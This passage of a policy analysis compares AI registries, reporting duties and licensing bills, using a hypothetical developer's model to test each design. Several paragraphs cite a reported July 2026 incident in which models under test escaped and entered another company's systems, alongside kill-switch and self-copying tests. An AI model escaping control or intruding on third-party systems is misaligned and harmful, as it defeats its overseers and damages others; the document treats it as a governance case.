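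The test results are the most important part of a registry entry and the least reliable, because Alder chooses its own tests and the design requires it only to describe them and share the results. McKernon and colleagues reject compulsory tests because the science is immature, but that immaturity also affects the tests developers run voluntarily. From Alder's entry, officials would learn at most what Alder knew, which would not show that Alder One was safe. The registry would still improve on relying on press releases, and comparing entries from several developers might reveal something that no single developer had noticed.

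The registry design leaves out the location of data centers, because saboteurs could use it, and the sources and copyright status of training data, because developers would fight that requirement hardest. But Hadfield's 2026 paper proposes recording the data's sources, so even close collaborators disagree about what a minimal entry should contain.

### Registering agents

Hadfield's separate, public register of agents is meant to let people who deal with an agent find out whom to sue. To show why they might need it, she uses the "Modern Turing Test" proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, in which an AI system has to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. An agent that could do this might sign supply contracts, rent warehouses and hire people. The agents on sale in mid-2025 stopped before each purchase for the user to enter a name and card number,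 so the other party knew who was buying, but developers intend to remove that step.

If the law made the user or the model's developer responsible for an agent's actions, the register would name that person or company. Hadfield thinks there is a reasonable chance that the law will eventually treat agents as legal persons, as it does corporations. Agents would then own assets and appear in court themselves, and the register would have to record what each one owned.

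This addresses one of the gaps in Karnow's scheme, which left out people who had no agreement with his registry, such as those living under Alef's flight paths. Hadfield likewise concludes that private registers of agents can govern only their own members, and that protecting third parties requires a public one. Her register would give injured people someone to sue but would not compensate them. A neighbor would still have to prove causation in court, and Karnow expected that step to fail.

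### Registries and reporting duties so far

The United States briefly had something close to the 2023 proposal. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to notify the federal government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequences. Developers also had to report how they protected the training process and the weights, and what they found when testers tried to make the model misbehave. Hadfield told a committee of Canada's Parliament that the order had partly adopted her registry, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. The order did not include the ban on unregistered models or the buyers' duty to check registration.

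In September 2024 the Commerce Department published draft rules requiring developers to report every quarter and include their plans for the next six months. Officials would have learned about a model well before its release, and much earlier than under the Convergence Analysis design. But no model had reached the main threshold when McKernon and colleagues wrote that month, and the Trump administration repealed the order in January 2025. The episode therefore provides almost no evidence of what a federal registry would achieve. Third Way, a Washington think tank, wrote in a 2026 memo that the federal government does not regulate the development of frontier models, though one of the bills in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, includes a registry.

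California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, follows the "trust but verify" approach of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which did not endorse any particular bill. Developers publish most of what they disclose under SB 53 on their own websites. The state receives two kinds of document. One is a report of any critical safety incident, due within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public, according to a Brookings summary. The other is a confidential summary of the risks from a large developer's internal use of its models. The statute, as quoted on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, requires this summary every three months but lets the developer specify another reasonable schedule, whereas in New York the office has to agree to any change.

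New York's register, due in January 2027, will list companies, not models. If Alder released five frontier models, it would still have one entry. The office will publish the list without the contact details. The disclosure statement covers only the first of the twelve fields in the sample entry. Large developers must publish the intended uses of each model and summaries of their risk assessments, but the New York State Senate's text does not require them to report a model's size, its training data or the amount of computation used to develop it. The state could therefore struggle to tell whether a developer near the threshold had crossed it.

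New York's office could fill some of these gaps because it can write regulations and consider further reporting requirements. California's agency lacks this broad power, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law firm also warns that both states' laws are likely targets of President Trump's executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI rules.

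The European Union's AI Act separates registration from safety requirements. Providers of high-risk AI, such as software used in education, policing or migration control, must register in an EU database, which McKernon and colleagues describe as mainly a contact directory. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

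Developers of general-purpose models have had a different duty since August 2025. They must notify the Commission, whose AI Office oversees these models, within two weeks of a model reaching 10²⁵ FLOP or of learning that it will. Alder One would reach that figure less than a tenth of the way through its training. Alder would not have to ask for permission, but it would then have to evaluate the model and reduce any systemic risks, so the EU requires more than registration.

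China's first register, announced in 2021, also began as a duty to notify. Providers of algorithms that could influence public opinion or mobilize people must file their name, their field and a self-assessment within ten days of launch. The rules for generative AI are stricter. Hadfield describes a 2024 draft standard under which a model must answer a set share of questions from a test bank "correctly", and she calls the system licensing. She is right, because a filing that depends on passing a test is in effect an approval. The Cyberspace Administration of China had announced 346 completed filings for generative AI services by the end of March 2025, but that figure does not show how many applicants failed.

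### Whether a list changes anything

Critics can point to July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a hacking test and entered Hugging Face's systems. California officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The result would probably be the same in New York, where the law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured, and generally counts harm to property only above $1 billion.

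Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks California should have adopted his earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to put safety and security protocols in place. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it after the hack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

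Supporters of registration can reply that the definition was badly drawn and that a legislature can change it without creating a licensing system. Ziosi and colleagues, who support California's approach, agree that the state must make sure it hears enough about serious incidents. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policies. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

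Disclosure can also put pressure on a company. OpenAI's published safety framework promised special safeguards for models with high hacking ability. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released such a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without them and had therefore broken SB 53, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI disputed this. The group could make the accusation only because California requires companies to publish their frameworks and follow them. Hadfield's registry would be confidential, so the Midas Project could not have read the entry. Government officials would have to look for such discrepancies themselves, and the case for a confidential registry depends heavily on whether a government would hire people able to do it.

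New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For Alder, which has $2 billion in annual revenue, the higher fine is 0.15% of revenue. A fine of 1% of revenue, in line with the Convergence Analysis approach, would be $20 million. Losing every business customer would cost Alder far more than either fine, so the strongest part of the 2023 proposal is the buyers' duty to check, which none of the American laws includes.

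### Whether registration would grow into licensing

McKernon and colleagues write that their registry is not meant as a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation. They then list measures it could support, including licensing, mandatory off-switches and limits on who may use the most powerful models. They also recommend that once good safety tests exist, developers should have to complete them in order to register. Since selling an unregistered model would be illegal, this requirement would make registration close to a license. Alder would fill in the same form, but an official could now reject it because a test was missing, and a later amendment could require a passing score.

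Hadfield's proposal has moved in this direction. The 2023 version mentions removing a model from the registry only as a penalty for inadequate or deceptive disclosure. In the 2026 version, the government could also suspend a registration after discovering a serious enough risk, even if the developer had been completely honest. Someone would have to judge which risks are serious enough, and opponents of licensing object to that kind of discretion. Suspension would also be less effective against models with openly published weights, because users can keep running copies they have already downloaded. Hadfield treats these models as too small to count as frontier models, but Third Way's list of frontier models includes one from DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for publishing its weights.

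So far, reporting requirements have both expanded and disappeared. China went from a simple filing to an exam within a few years, under a government that wanted control over the models' output. The American reporting rule ended after 15 months. A legislature worried that a registry would turn into licensing could require the office to accept every complete entry and allow suspension only for fraud, so any further power would need a new law. Supporters would add that a later decision to license models would at least rest on evidence. This won't persuade people who oppose licensing in principle, but it should carry some weight with those who object that governments don't yet know enough to do it well.

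### Whether the file would be worth stealing

A registry would put sensitive facts about every leading developer in one place. McKernon and colleagues acknowledge the danger and cite the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, in which a group based in China obtained 22.1 million records. Their main defense is to limit what the registry collects. It would hold no weights or training data, and only a general description of each model's architecture, so a thief who copied the whole file could not run or rebuild Alder One.

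The thief could still learn a good deal from two fields. The security entry describes how Alder protects its weights, and the test results show which dangerous tasks the model can help with. Alder already keeps both on its own computers, so the registry would add a second target, and a more attractive one because it would also cover Alder's competitors. New York's law limits access to authorized staff and exempts incident reports from public records requests, but it also allows the office to send reports to other government bodies, which would have to protect their copies too. Officials could reduce the risk by reading the most sensitive documents at the developer's premises and recording only their conclusions, but they would then have less to consult in an emergency, when they might need the details within hours.

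## The case for licensing by a dedicated regulator

A registry's officials could read in Alder's entry that Alder One gives amateurs some help toward a biological weapon, but they would have no power to keep it off the market. Supporters of licensing want a regulator to have that power, and they want developers to wait for its decision before releasing a model. They argue that some harms from AI cannot be reversed or compensated, and that these harms can begin while a developer is still training a model or using it internally, before any existing regulator has jurisdiction. They also argue that developers have commercial reasons to release models too early and that only a permanent expert staff can judge whether a model is safe, so a body with such a staff should have to give permission first.

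This argument combines a case for licensing with a case for a new agency. Irreversible harm and commercial pressure are reasons to require permission, which an existing agency could grant. The need for expertise is a reason to create a specialized body, whether or not it issues licenses. The point about timing mainly supports giving some body authority over developers before they have a product to sell.

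### Harm that a developer could not pay for

The threat of a lawsuit deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose Alder would go bankrupt after paying $10 billion, and its model Alder One has a 1-in-1,000 chance of helping someone start an epidemic that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss to the public is $1 billion, but the expected cost to Alder is only $10 million. If releasing the model would earn Alder $100 million, it has a financial reason to go ahead even though the expected harm is ten times the profit. Economists call a defendant in this position judgment-proof. Compulsory insurance would help a little, but the coverage on sale for AI risks is tiny compared with such a loss, and no payment compensates people who have died.

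That is a strong reason to intervene before a disaster, but it justifies licensing only if the harm prevented exceeds the benefits lost by making everyone wait. Suppose a review would catch 30% of the models that would otherwise cause such an epidemic, and the public would lose $200 million in benefits if Alder One were delayed. If the risk is 1 in 1,000, the review prevents an average of $300 million in harm and is worthwhile, but if the risk is 1 in 10,000, the average falls to $30 million and the review isn't justified. Nobody can yet estimate such a risk to within a factor of ten, so people who accept all the other premises can still disagree about licensing.

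A power to halt models after release would avoid most of the drawbacks of delaying a model's release. It suits harms that build up gradually, such as a wave of fraud, because officials have time to notice and react. It is much less effective against an epidemic, or against a model whose weights people have already downloaded. The case for licensing therefore depends on sudden, very large harms. A problem such as biased hiring software does little to justify a license, because a court can order an employer to fix it.

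### Harm that begins before release

The OpenAI models that entered Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were being tested. No hospital, bank or carmaker was selling them in a product, so the regulators of those industries had nothing to inspect. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that includes Consumer Reports and Public Citizen cited incidents of this kind in a September letter to Senate leaders. They asked for binding government standards and more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally", but did not ask for licenses or a new agency.

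A license required only at release would not have prevented the July incident, because OpenAI could have run the same test without one. Supporters who rely on such cases need a rule that covers training or internal use, but most licensing proposals focus on release.

Congress could also give authority over early development to an existing department. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies.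 The bill would give the government this power without creating a license or a dedicated agency.

### Pressure to release early

Suppose Alder and its closest competitor each want three more months to test a new model. If Alder waits alone, it expects to lose a fifth of its customers, worth $400 million a year. If both wait, neither loses any. Neither company wants to wait alone, but each would accept a rule that bound them both.

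Many people in the industry seem to want help with this problem. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which the office describes as a response, is much more modest. It directs the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models, to track how well AI systems can develop their successors.

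Any binding rule could solve the problem in the example. Congress could require every developer to test for three months and then let each decide whether to release. Under licensing, a regulator also judges the results. Supporters consider this essential because the pressure that makes a company hurry also affects how its managers interpret an ambiguous test. If Alder One helps amateurs with two of the twelve steps toward a biological weapon, Alder's managers have a large financial interest in concluding that two steps are too few to matter.

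In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) draws a lesson from social media, where he thinks Congress failed by letting companies regulate themselves. Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, where many AI companies are based, called independent monitors inside the companies one of the most promising ideas in September and introduced a licensing bill in December. A national license would not slow a foreign company that sells its models elsewhere, so the argument from competition is stronger for American companies racing one another than for a race between countries.

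### Who can judge the evidence

The lawyer Matthew Scherer concluded in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) that an agency was better suited than a court to assessing the safety of AI in advance. In his comparison, a judge hears about one accident, after it has happened, from experts the two sides have hired. A permanent regulator can hire its own specialists, examine a model before anyone is hurt and compare results from several developers.

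That is a good argument for a specialized staff, but it doesn't show that the staff must belong to a new agency. CAISI already works inside an existing department, and private examiners could also employ the experts. In comments on a proposed framework for frontier AI, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, says that with only about five frontier labs, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a private market built from scratch. It also warns that a requirement to pass an assessment before release would be only as effective as CAISI's capacity allows.

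A hypothetical workload shows why a regulator's capacity matters. If five labs each release four major versions a year, and each review occupies ten specialists for six weeks, the regulator needs 1,200 weeks of work, or about 26 people working 46 weeks a year. If the labs release new versions every month instead, the regulator needs about 78 people to complete 60 reviews a year. With only 26, it would either fall behind by 40 reviews a year, delaying harmless models, or cut each review to two weeks and miss more dangerous ones.

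### From an advisory commission to a license

Early proposals for a federal agency were mostly about expertise. In *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (2014), the law professor Ryan Calo described how the Transportation Department turned to NASA engineers when Toyota cars seemed to accelerate on their own. He wanted a standing body with that kind of knowledge. It would have advised other agencies, courts and lawmakers but, at least at first, would not have made rules about how people used robots.

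Scherer's agency would have certified AI systems without forbidding uncertified ones. Someone injured by a certified system would have to prove that a company had been negligent, while the makers and sellers of an uncertified system would be strictly liable. Alder could release Alder One without a certificate if it was willing to pay for any harm, however careful it had been. This leaves developers free to go ahead, but it fails in the epidemic example because Alder cannot pay.

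The lawyer Andrew Tutt went further in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). He proposed an agency that would sort algorithms by design, complexity and potential for harm, and keep the most dangerous kinds off the market until trials showed they were safe and effective. He modeled this on the Food and Drug Administration's control over new drugs.

Licensing entered mainstream politics on May 16, 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified to a Senate subcommittee. He said he would form a new agency to issue and revoke licenses for AI work above a certain scale of capabilities. He also recommended safety standards, such as tests of whether a model could copy itself, and audits by independent experts. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who also testified, preferred to regulate particular uses of AI and rely on existing authorities.

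The subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published their framework that September. An independent oversight body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a license, a company would have to register information about its models, test them before deployment, manage their risks and report harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants. Alongside licensing, the framework called for letting people sue AI companies for harm.

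Political support then declined. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts the period when OpenAI openly favored licensing with a later one in which the federal government, worried about overregulation, opposed state laws on frontier AI. Blumenthal and Hawley also became more cautious, moving from proposing a license to proposing research on whether to have one. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would set up a federal testing program to give Congress evidence for later regulation. The program's final plan would have to recommend licensing requirements, among other measures, but Congress would still have to enact them. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, an analysis by MIRI, a research institute that fears human extinction from AI, notes that the plan is due within 360 days and could also recommend a new agency. According to Solender's *AI panic sparks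 rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026), the senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill by September 2026.

*A Narrow Path* (2024), published by ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, proposes a much stricter design. A national regulator would issue separate licenses for training powerful models, operating large computing facilities and building applications that extend a model's abilities. The rules would tighten as models became more powerful. Alder would apply before training Alder One, its cloud company would need its own license, and the software firm that built the hospital scheduling product might need a third. This design fits the premise about early harm better than a release license does, but officials would have to judge a model that does not exist yet, relying on Alder's plans and tests of earlier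 models.

### The bills of 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft would make CAISI permanent, under a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary. The Cato Institute lists transparency duties, spending on research and training, and limits on state laws among the main provisions, but none of these is a licensing requirement.

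Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls that fast for Congress on any subject. Trahan has since revised the bill. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of their SAFE AI Act in November and a discussion draft soon after.

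A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Barrett (2026) in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. It would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits and pause advanced AI development, according to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026).

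| Proposal | Status and start date | Body created | Who or what it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 4 | A permanent CAISI in the Commerce Department | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Introduced July 23; first safety frameworks and audits due a year after enactment | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with more duties for bigger companies |
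| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Trahan's bill, with no Republican sponsor | A regulator in the Commerce Department | Developers of advanced AI |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced December 3 | A regulator in the Commerce Department | Advanced AI models |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft; emergency powers start almost immediately, most other measures after 18 months | A regulator in the Commerce Department, with new powers for CAISI | Frontier models and their developers |
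| Sanders-Casar bill | Introduced in September | A Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence | Superintelligence, "precursor" systems and advanced AI development |

The bills differ more in the powers they would grant.

| Proposal | Registry and checks | Approval before release | Power to halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Transparency duties | No | None among its main provisions |
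| FRONTIER Act, July version | Public registry of large developers; yearly audits; private examiners for the largest | No | Emergency orders lasting 45 or 90 days |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Private examiners; no binding federal safety standards | No | Government can block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Private examiners | Yes | Government can block dangerous models |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block release | Emergency orders |
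| Sanders-Casar bill | Policing by the new department | No license; an outright ban on superintelligence | A pause on advanced development |

The MONITOR Act is the only full licensing bill, but Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three latest proposals. Under the SAFE AI Act, government staff would test models before developers used them internally as well as before release. CAISI could require a company to keep meaningful human oversight and to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. A license to release a finished model would not cover internal use or automated research. The bill's weakness is its timing. If the president signed it in January 2027, most of its rules would start in July 2028, and Alder could train and release several models in between.

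Congress also quickly changed how its bills treat state laws. The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought this provision made it harmful overall. The July bill was narrower. It would stop states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties for catastrophic risk, but would leave laws on child safety and consumer protection alone. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had criticized the draft, then backed the bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that a Senate draft in September still combined a power to block unsafe models with an override of state laws. None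 of the three bills under consideration in December would override stronger state laws.

That change may have lost the bill votes. Several sponsors of the July bill praised it for replacing a patchwork of state rules, and Obernolte has not joined the revised version. But Maloy, the Republican behind the SAFE AI Act, said she liked that it left room for Utah to set its own safeguards, so Republicans do not all want the same terms.

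Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework instead of a bill. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) describes six principles to guide legislation and executive action on catastrophic risks and other harms. Democrats take control of Congress in January, so she could soon have more influence.

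### Alder under the FRONTIER Act

The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers any developer that starts to train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including later training, and classifies developers by size. A "large" developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months. A "very large" one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. Alder earns $2 billion a year, or $6 billion over 36 months. If it spent $4 billion on AI development in that time, it would meet the revenue threshold for "very large" but not the spending threshold, so it would count as "large".

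Alder first publishes a safety framework that explains how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The new Under Secretary sets minimum requirements for the framework. Alder also joins the public registry and hires an outside auditor, who checks each year whether Alder follows the framework.

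Alder then tests Alder One and finds that the model helps amateurs with two of the twelve steps toward a biological weapon. Alder's framework must explain how the company uses such results to decide on deployment and internal use, but Alder makes the decision itself. It must report any catastrophic risk it finds and publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks by the day of release. It can then begin selling the model. Breaking these rules can cost Alder up to $1 million per violation per day, so a single violation lasting thirty days could cost up to $30 million, or 1.5% of its yearly revenue.

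Now suppose the test results worry officials. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Commerce Secretary can restrict Alder One only after finding an "imminent" catastrophic risk, meaning one that is present or impending. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal requires a new finding. Alder can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court. If all of Alder's revenue came from Alder One, obeying both orders for their full terms would cost it about $740 million. Defying them would cost up to $10 million a day for each violation, nearly twice Alder's daily revenue of $5.5 million.

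Two of twelve steps would probably not meet that test, so Alder One would stay on sale. The emergency power is designed for clear danger, but the people who worry most about frontier AI expect the evidence to be unclear until it is too late.

If Alder One later escaped from a test, Alder would have to report it, because the July bill counts any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt. The bill would therefore cover a case like OpenAI's, which fell outside California's rule. But the Under Secretary can only raise the computation threshold, so if Alder learned to build an equally capable model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the new model would fall outside the Act until Congress lowered the threshold.

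### Alder under the MONITOR Act

Under Schiff's bill, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, Alder would need approval from the new regulator in the Commerce Department before releasing Alder One. An independent verification organization (IVO), a private examiner, would evaluate the model, and Alder would submit the results to the regulator.

The officials would have the same finding about the twelve steps, but they would not have to show that a disaster was near. They could ask for another test, or for proof that Alder's filters block the dangerous answers. If this took 90 days, it would delay about $490 million of Alder's revenue. Alder would therefore have a strong incentive to answer quickly and thoroughly, whereas under the July FRONTIER Act it gains from every day that officials remain undecided.

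A plainly harmless model would reach the market under either bill, though after different delays. A plainly dangerous one would probably stay off the market under both, provided the Secretary acted fast enough under the FRONTIER Act. The bills differ most for a model like Alder One, whose tests leave real doubt about its safety. Licensing puts the burden of that doubt on the developer, while an emergency power leaves the public exposed to the risk. Whether that favors the MONITOR Act depends on how often doubtful models turn out to be dangerous, the same unknown as in the epidemic example.

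### A new office inside the Commerce Department

People who want a dedicated regulator usually want it to be independent. Blumenthal and Hawley asked for an independent oversight body in 2023, and an independent commission's members typically serve fixed terms, so the president cannot easily replace them after an unwelcome decision. An office in the Commerce Department has less protection. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce, a member of the president's Cabinet, would issue the emergency orders and appoint the Under Secretary, who would write the rules, run the registry and license IVOs. A White House that wanted to protect a favored company, or to punish one it disliked, would need to persuade only one person. The bill does limit misuse by requiring written findings, expiry dates, court review and reports to Congress.

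The arrangement does not fully satisfy opponents of a new agency either. It uses an existing department, and CAISI would give it some experienced staff, but it still adds a new official who makes rules for one industry. Existing regulators would have to coordinate with that official whenever a frontier model was used in a medical device or a car. The Great American AI Act comes closer to the opponents' position because it mostly gives a legal basis to an existing body.

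A regulator inside a department is not necessarily weak. The FDA, Tutt's model for licensing algorithms, is part of the Department of Health and Human Services. A higher rank also does not guarantee independence. The Department of Artificial Intelligence in the Sanders-Casar bill would be a Cabinet department dedicated entirely to AI, but its secretary would answer to the president, as the Commerce Secretary does.

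## The case against creating a new agency

The revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, while the Sanders-Casar bill would create a separate Department of Artificial Intelligence. Some opponents of a new agency want little regulation of AI by anyone. Others want existing agencies and courts to handle AI, and still others want strong public safeguards but distrust a single powerful regulator.

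### Who opposes a new agency

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that American AI policy should keep freedom to innovate as its default. In testimony to a House subcommittee in March 2024, he noted that the federal government already had 2.2 million civilian workers in 436 departments. He asked Congress to review those departments' powers before building an "entirely new regulatory superstructure". Londoño (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute adds in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that heavier rules would have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light ones.

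Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer in 2023, would give existing regulators more to do. In *Testimony of Christina Montgomery* (2023), she asked senators to require impact assessments for high-risk uses of AI, and in an opinion article in The Hill, *Why a single AI regulator just won't work*, she proposed "making every agency an AI agency". She also wants the law to hold those responsible for harm to account. Thierer would build on existing powers too, but he would ideally limit lawsuits over AI by extending to it the protection of Section 230, a 1996 law that shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post.

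The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favor more public action, but not through one regulator. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they recommend "resilience", meaning many defenses spread across society. They think a strategy of keeping powerful models out of the wrong hands is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) likewise favors spending on cyber defenses over tighter control of models.

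Narayanan and Kapoor admit that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, partly because the federal government is slow to adapt. *AI as Normal Technology* describes what they regard as the median outcome and does not estimate probabilities, but the case for licensing depends on unlikely disasters. Someone could therefore accept their forecast and still support licensing because of a 1-in-1,000 risk of disaster.

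Some officials reject a new agency but not government approval. On May 6, 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said that an executive order might have companies prove new models safe before releasing them, "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Five days later he said that nobody in the White House wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs", according to Bloomberg's *No new bureaucracy to police AI products in the US, Hassett says* (2026). The two remarks are compatible, because existing officials could approve the models. But that would not address objections to the approval itself, such as those in Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, whose writers also opposed AI licensing in 2023.

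### Regulating the use or the model

Montgomery wanted Congress to regulate AI by its uses. She told the senators that the safety rules for desks and aircraft have little to do with the wrench used to assemble them. The Federal Railroad Administration knows the railroad industry, while an AI agency would start without that knowledge. A regulator that knows how AI is being used can also set a sensible standard, since a 2% error rate might be acceptable in a hospital's staff schedule but not in its drug doses.

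This works well when the harm passes through a regulated business. But if an amateur at home asks Alder One how to grow a pathogen, no hospital or railroad is involved, and no sector regulator has a reason to be watching. Such misuse is also hard to spot in advance, because a biology student could be given the same answer. Montgomery assured the senators in 2023 that AI systems were "within our control today". That claim has been harder to make since OpenAI's models escaped from a test in July 2026.

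Even Montgomery's plan would regulate more than how AI is used. She would require developers to disclose technical information about how they built a model, how well it performs and what data they trained it on. Alder would have to disclose this information before anyone had chosen a use for Alder One, so Congress would still have to decide which body would enforce the requirement.

### Time, staff and overlapping powers

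Montgomery thinks a new agency would take years to create and would complicate existing overlaps. Stanford HAI also warns that an AI "super-regulator" risks redundant, ambiguous or conflicting jurisdiction. Suppose a company builds a scan-reading tool on Alder One. The toolmaker could not satisfy both regulators if the FDA wanted the underlying model to stay the same, so that the tool's test results remained valid, while an AI regulator ordered Alder to fix a security flaw within 30 days.

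The staff shortage, however, is at least as serious for existing agencies. Mahmood (2026), in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, blames pay caps, slow hiring and divestment rules, which can force recruits to sell their shares. In the previous section's workload example, one regulator needed about 26 specialists to review 20 model versions a year. If eight agencies each reviewed the same models, they would need 208, though they would more likely share the work or skip it.

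Montgomery partly accepts this. She wants Congress to charter an AI Center of Competence, which would advise the agencies but not regulate anyone. At the hearing where she testified, the New York University researcher Gary Marcus said that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) could already respond to abuses of AI. According to American Banker's *How would new regulations on advanced AI affect banks*, he still wanted a cabinet-level organization to provide expertise and coordination. Both would put AI experts in one place, but they disagree about whether that body should be able to give orders.

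A new agency can open quickly if it inherits staff. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in July 2010, and it opened a year later with powers and some employees from older agencies. It could also recruit from a large body of experienced bank examiners. An AI regulator could start with CAISI's testers, but the government has no comparable supply of people who can test frontier models.

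### Protection for large companies

In their 2023 newsletter article *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that licensing would leave only a handful of companies able to develop the best models. They expect this to make some risks worse. If thousands of apps run on one model, a security flaw in it affects all of them. If many employers screen applicants with the same tool, a person it rejects could be turned down by all of those employers.

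Suppose a license costs $20 million per model for tests, lawyers and staff time. That is 1% of Alder's yearly revenue, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $40 million. Supporters of licensing reply that a compute threshold would exempt the start-up. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million. A company that can afford that training run can probably afford another 14% for the license.

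Kapoor and Narayanan point out that training keeps getting cheaper. The effect on licensing depends on why. If the rental price of computing halved every two years, the same run would cost $35 million after four years, and the license would add 58%. More small companies would then face a cost that Congress had meant for large ones. If better algorithms made training cheaper, a start-up could build an equally capable model below the threshold without a license. That would help competition but defeat the purpose of the rule.

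The article also argues that governments could not enforce licensing, because malicious developers would ignore it. But a rule that nobody can enforce seems unlikely to protect big companies. Licensing could still protect them if honest start-ups obeyed the rule and criminals did not, but then enforcement would be less of a problem, because few criminals can spend $139 million on a training run.

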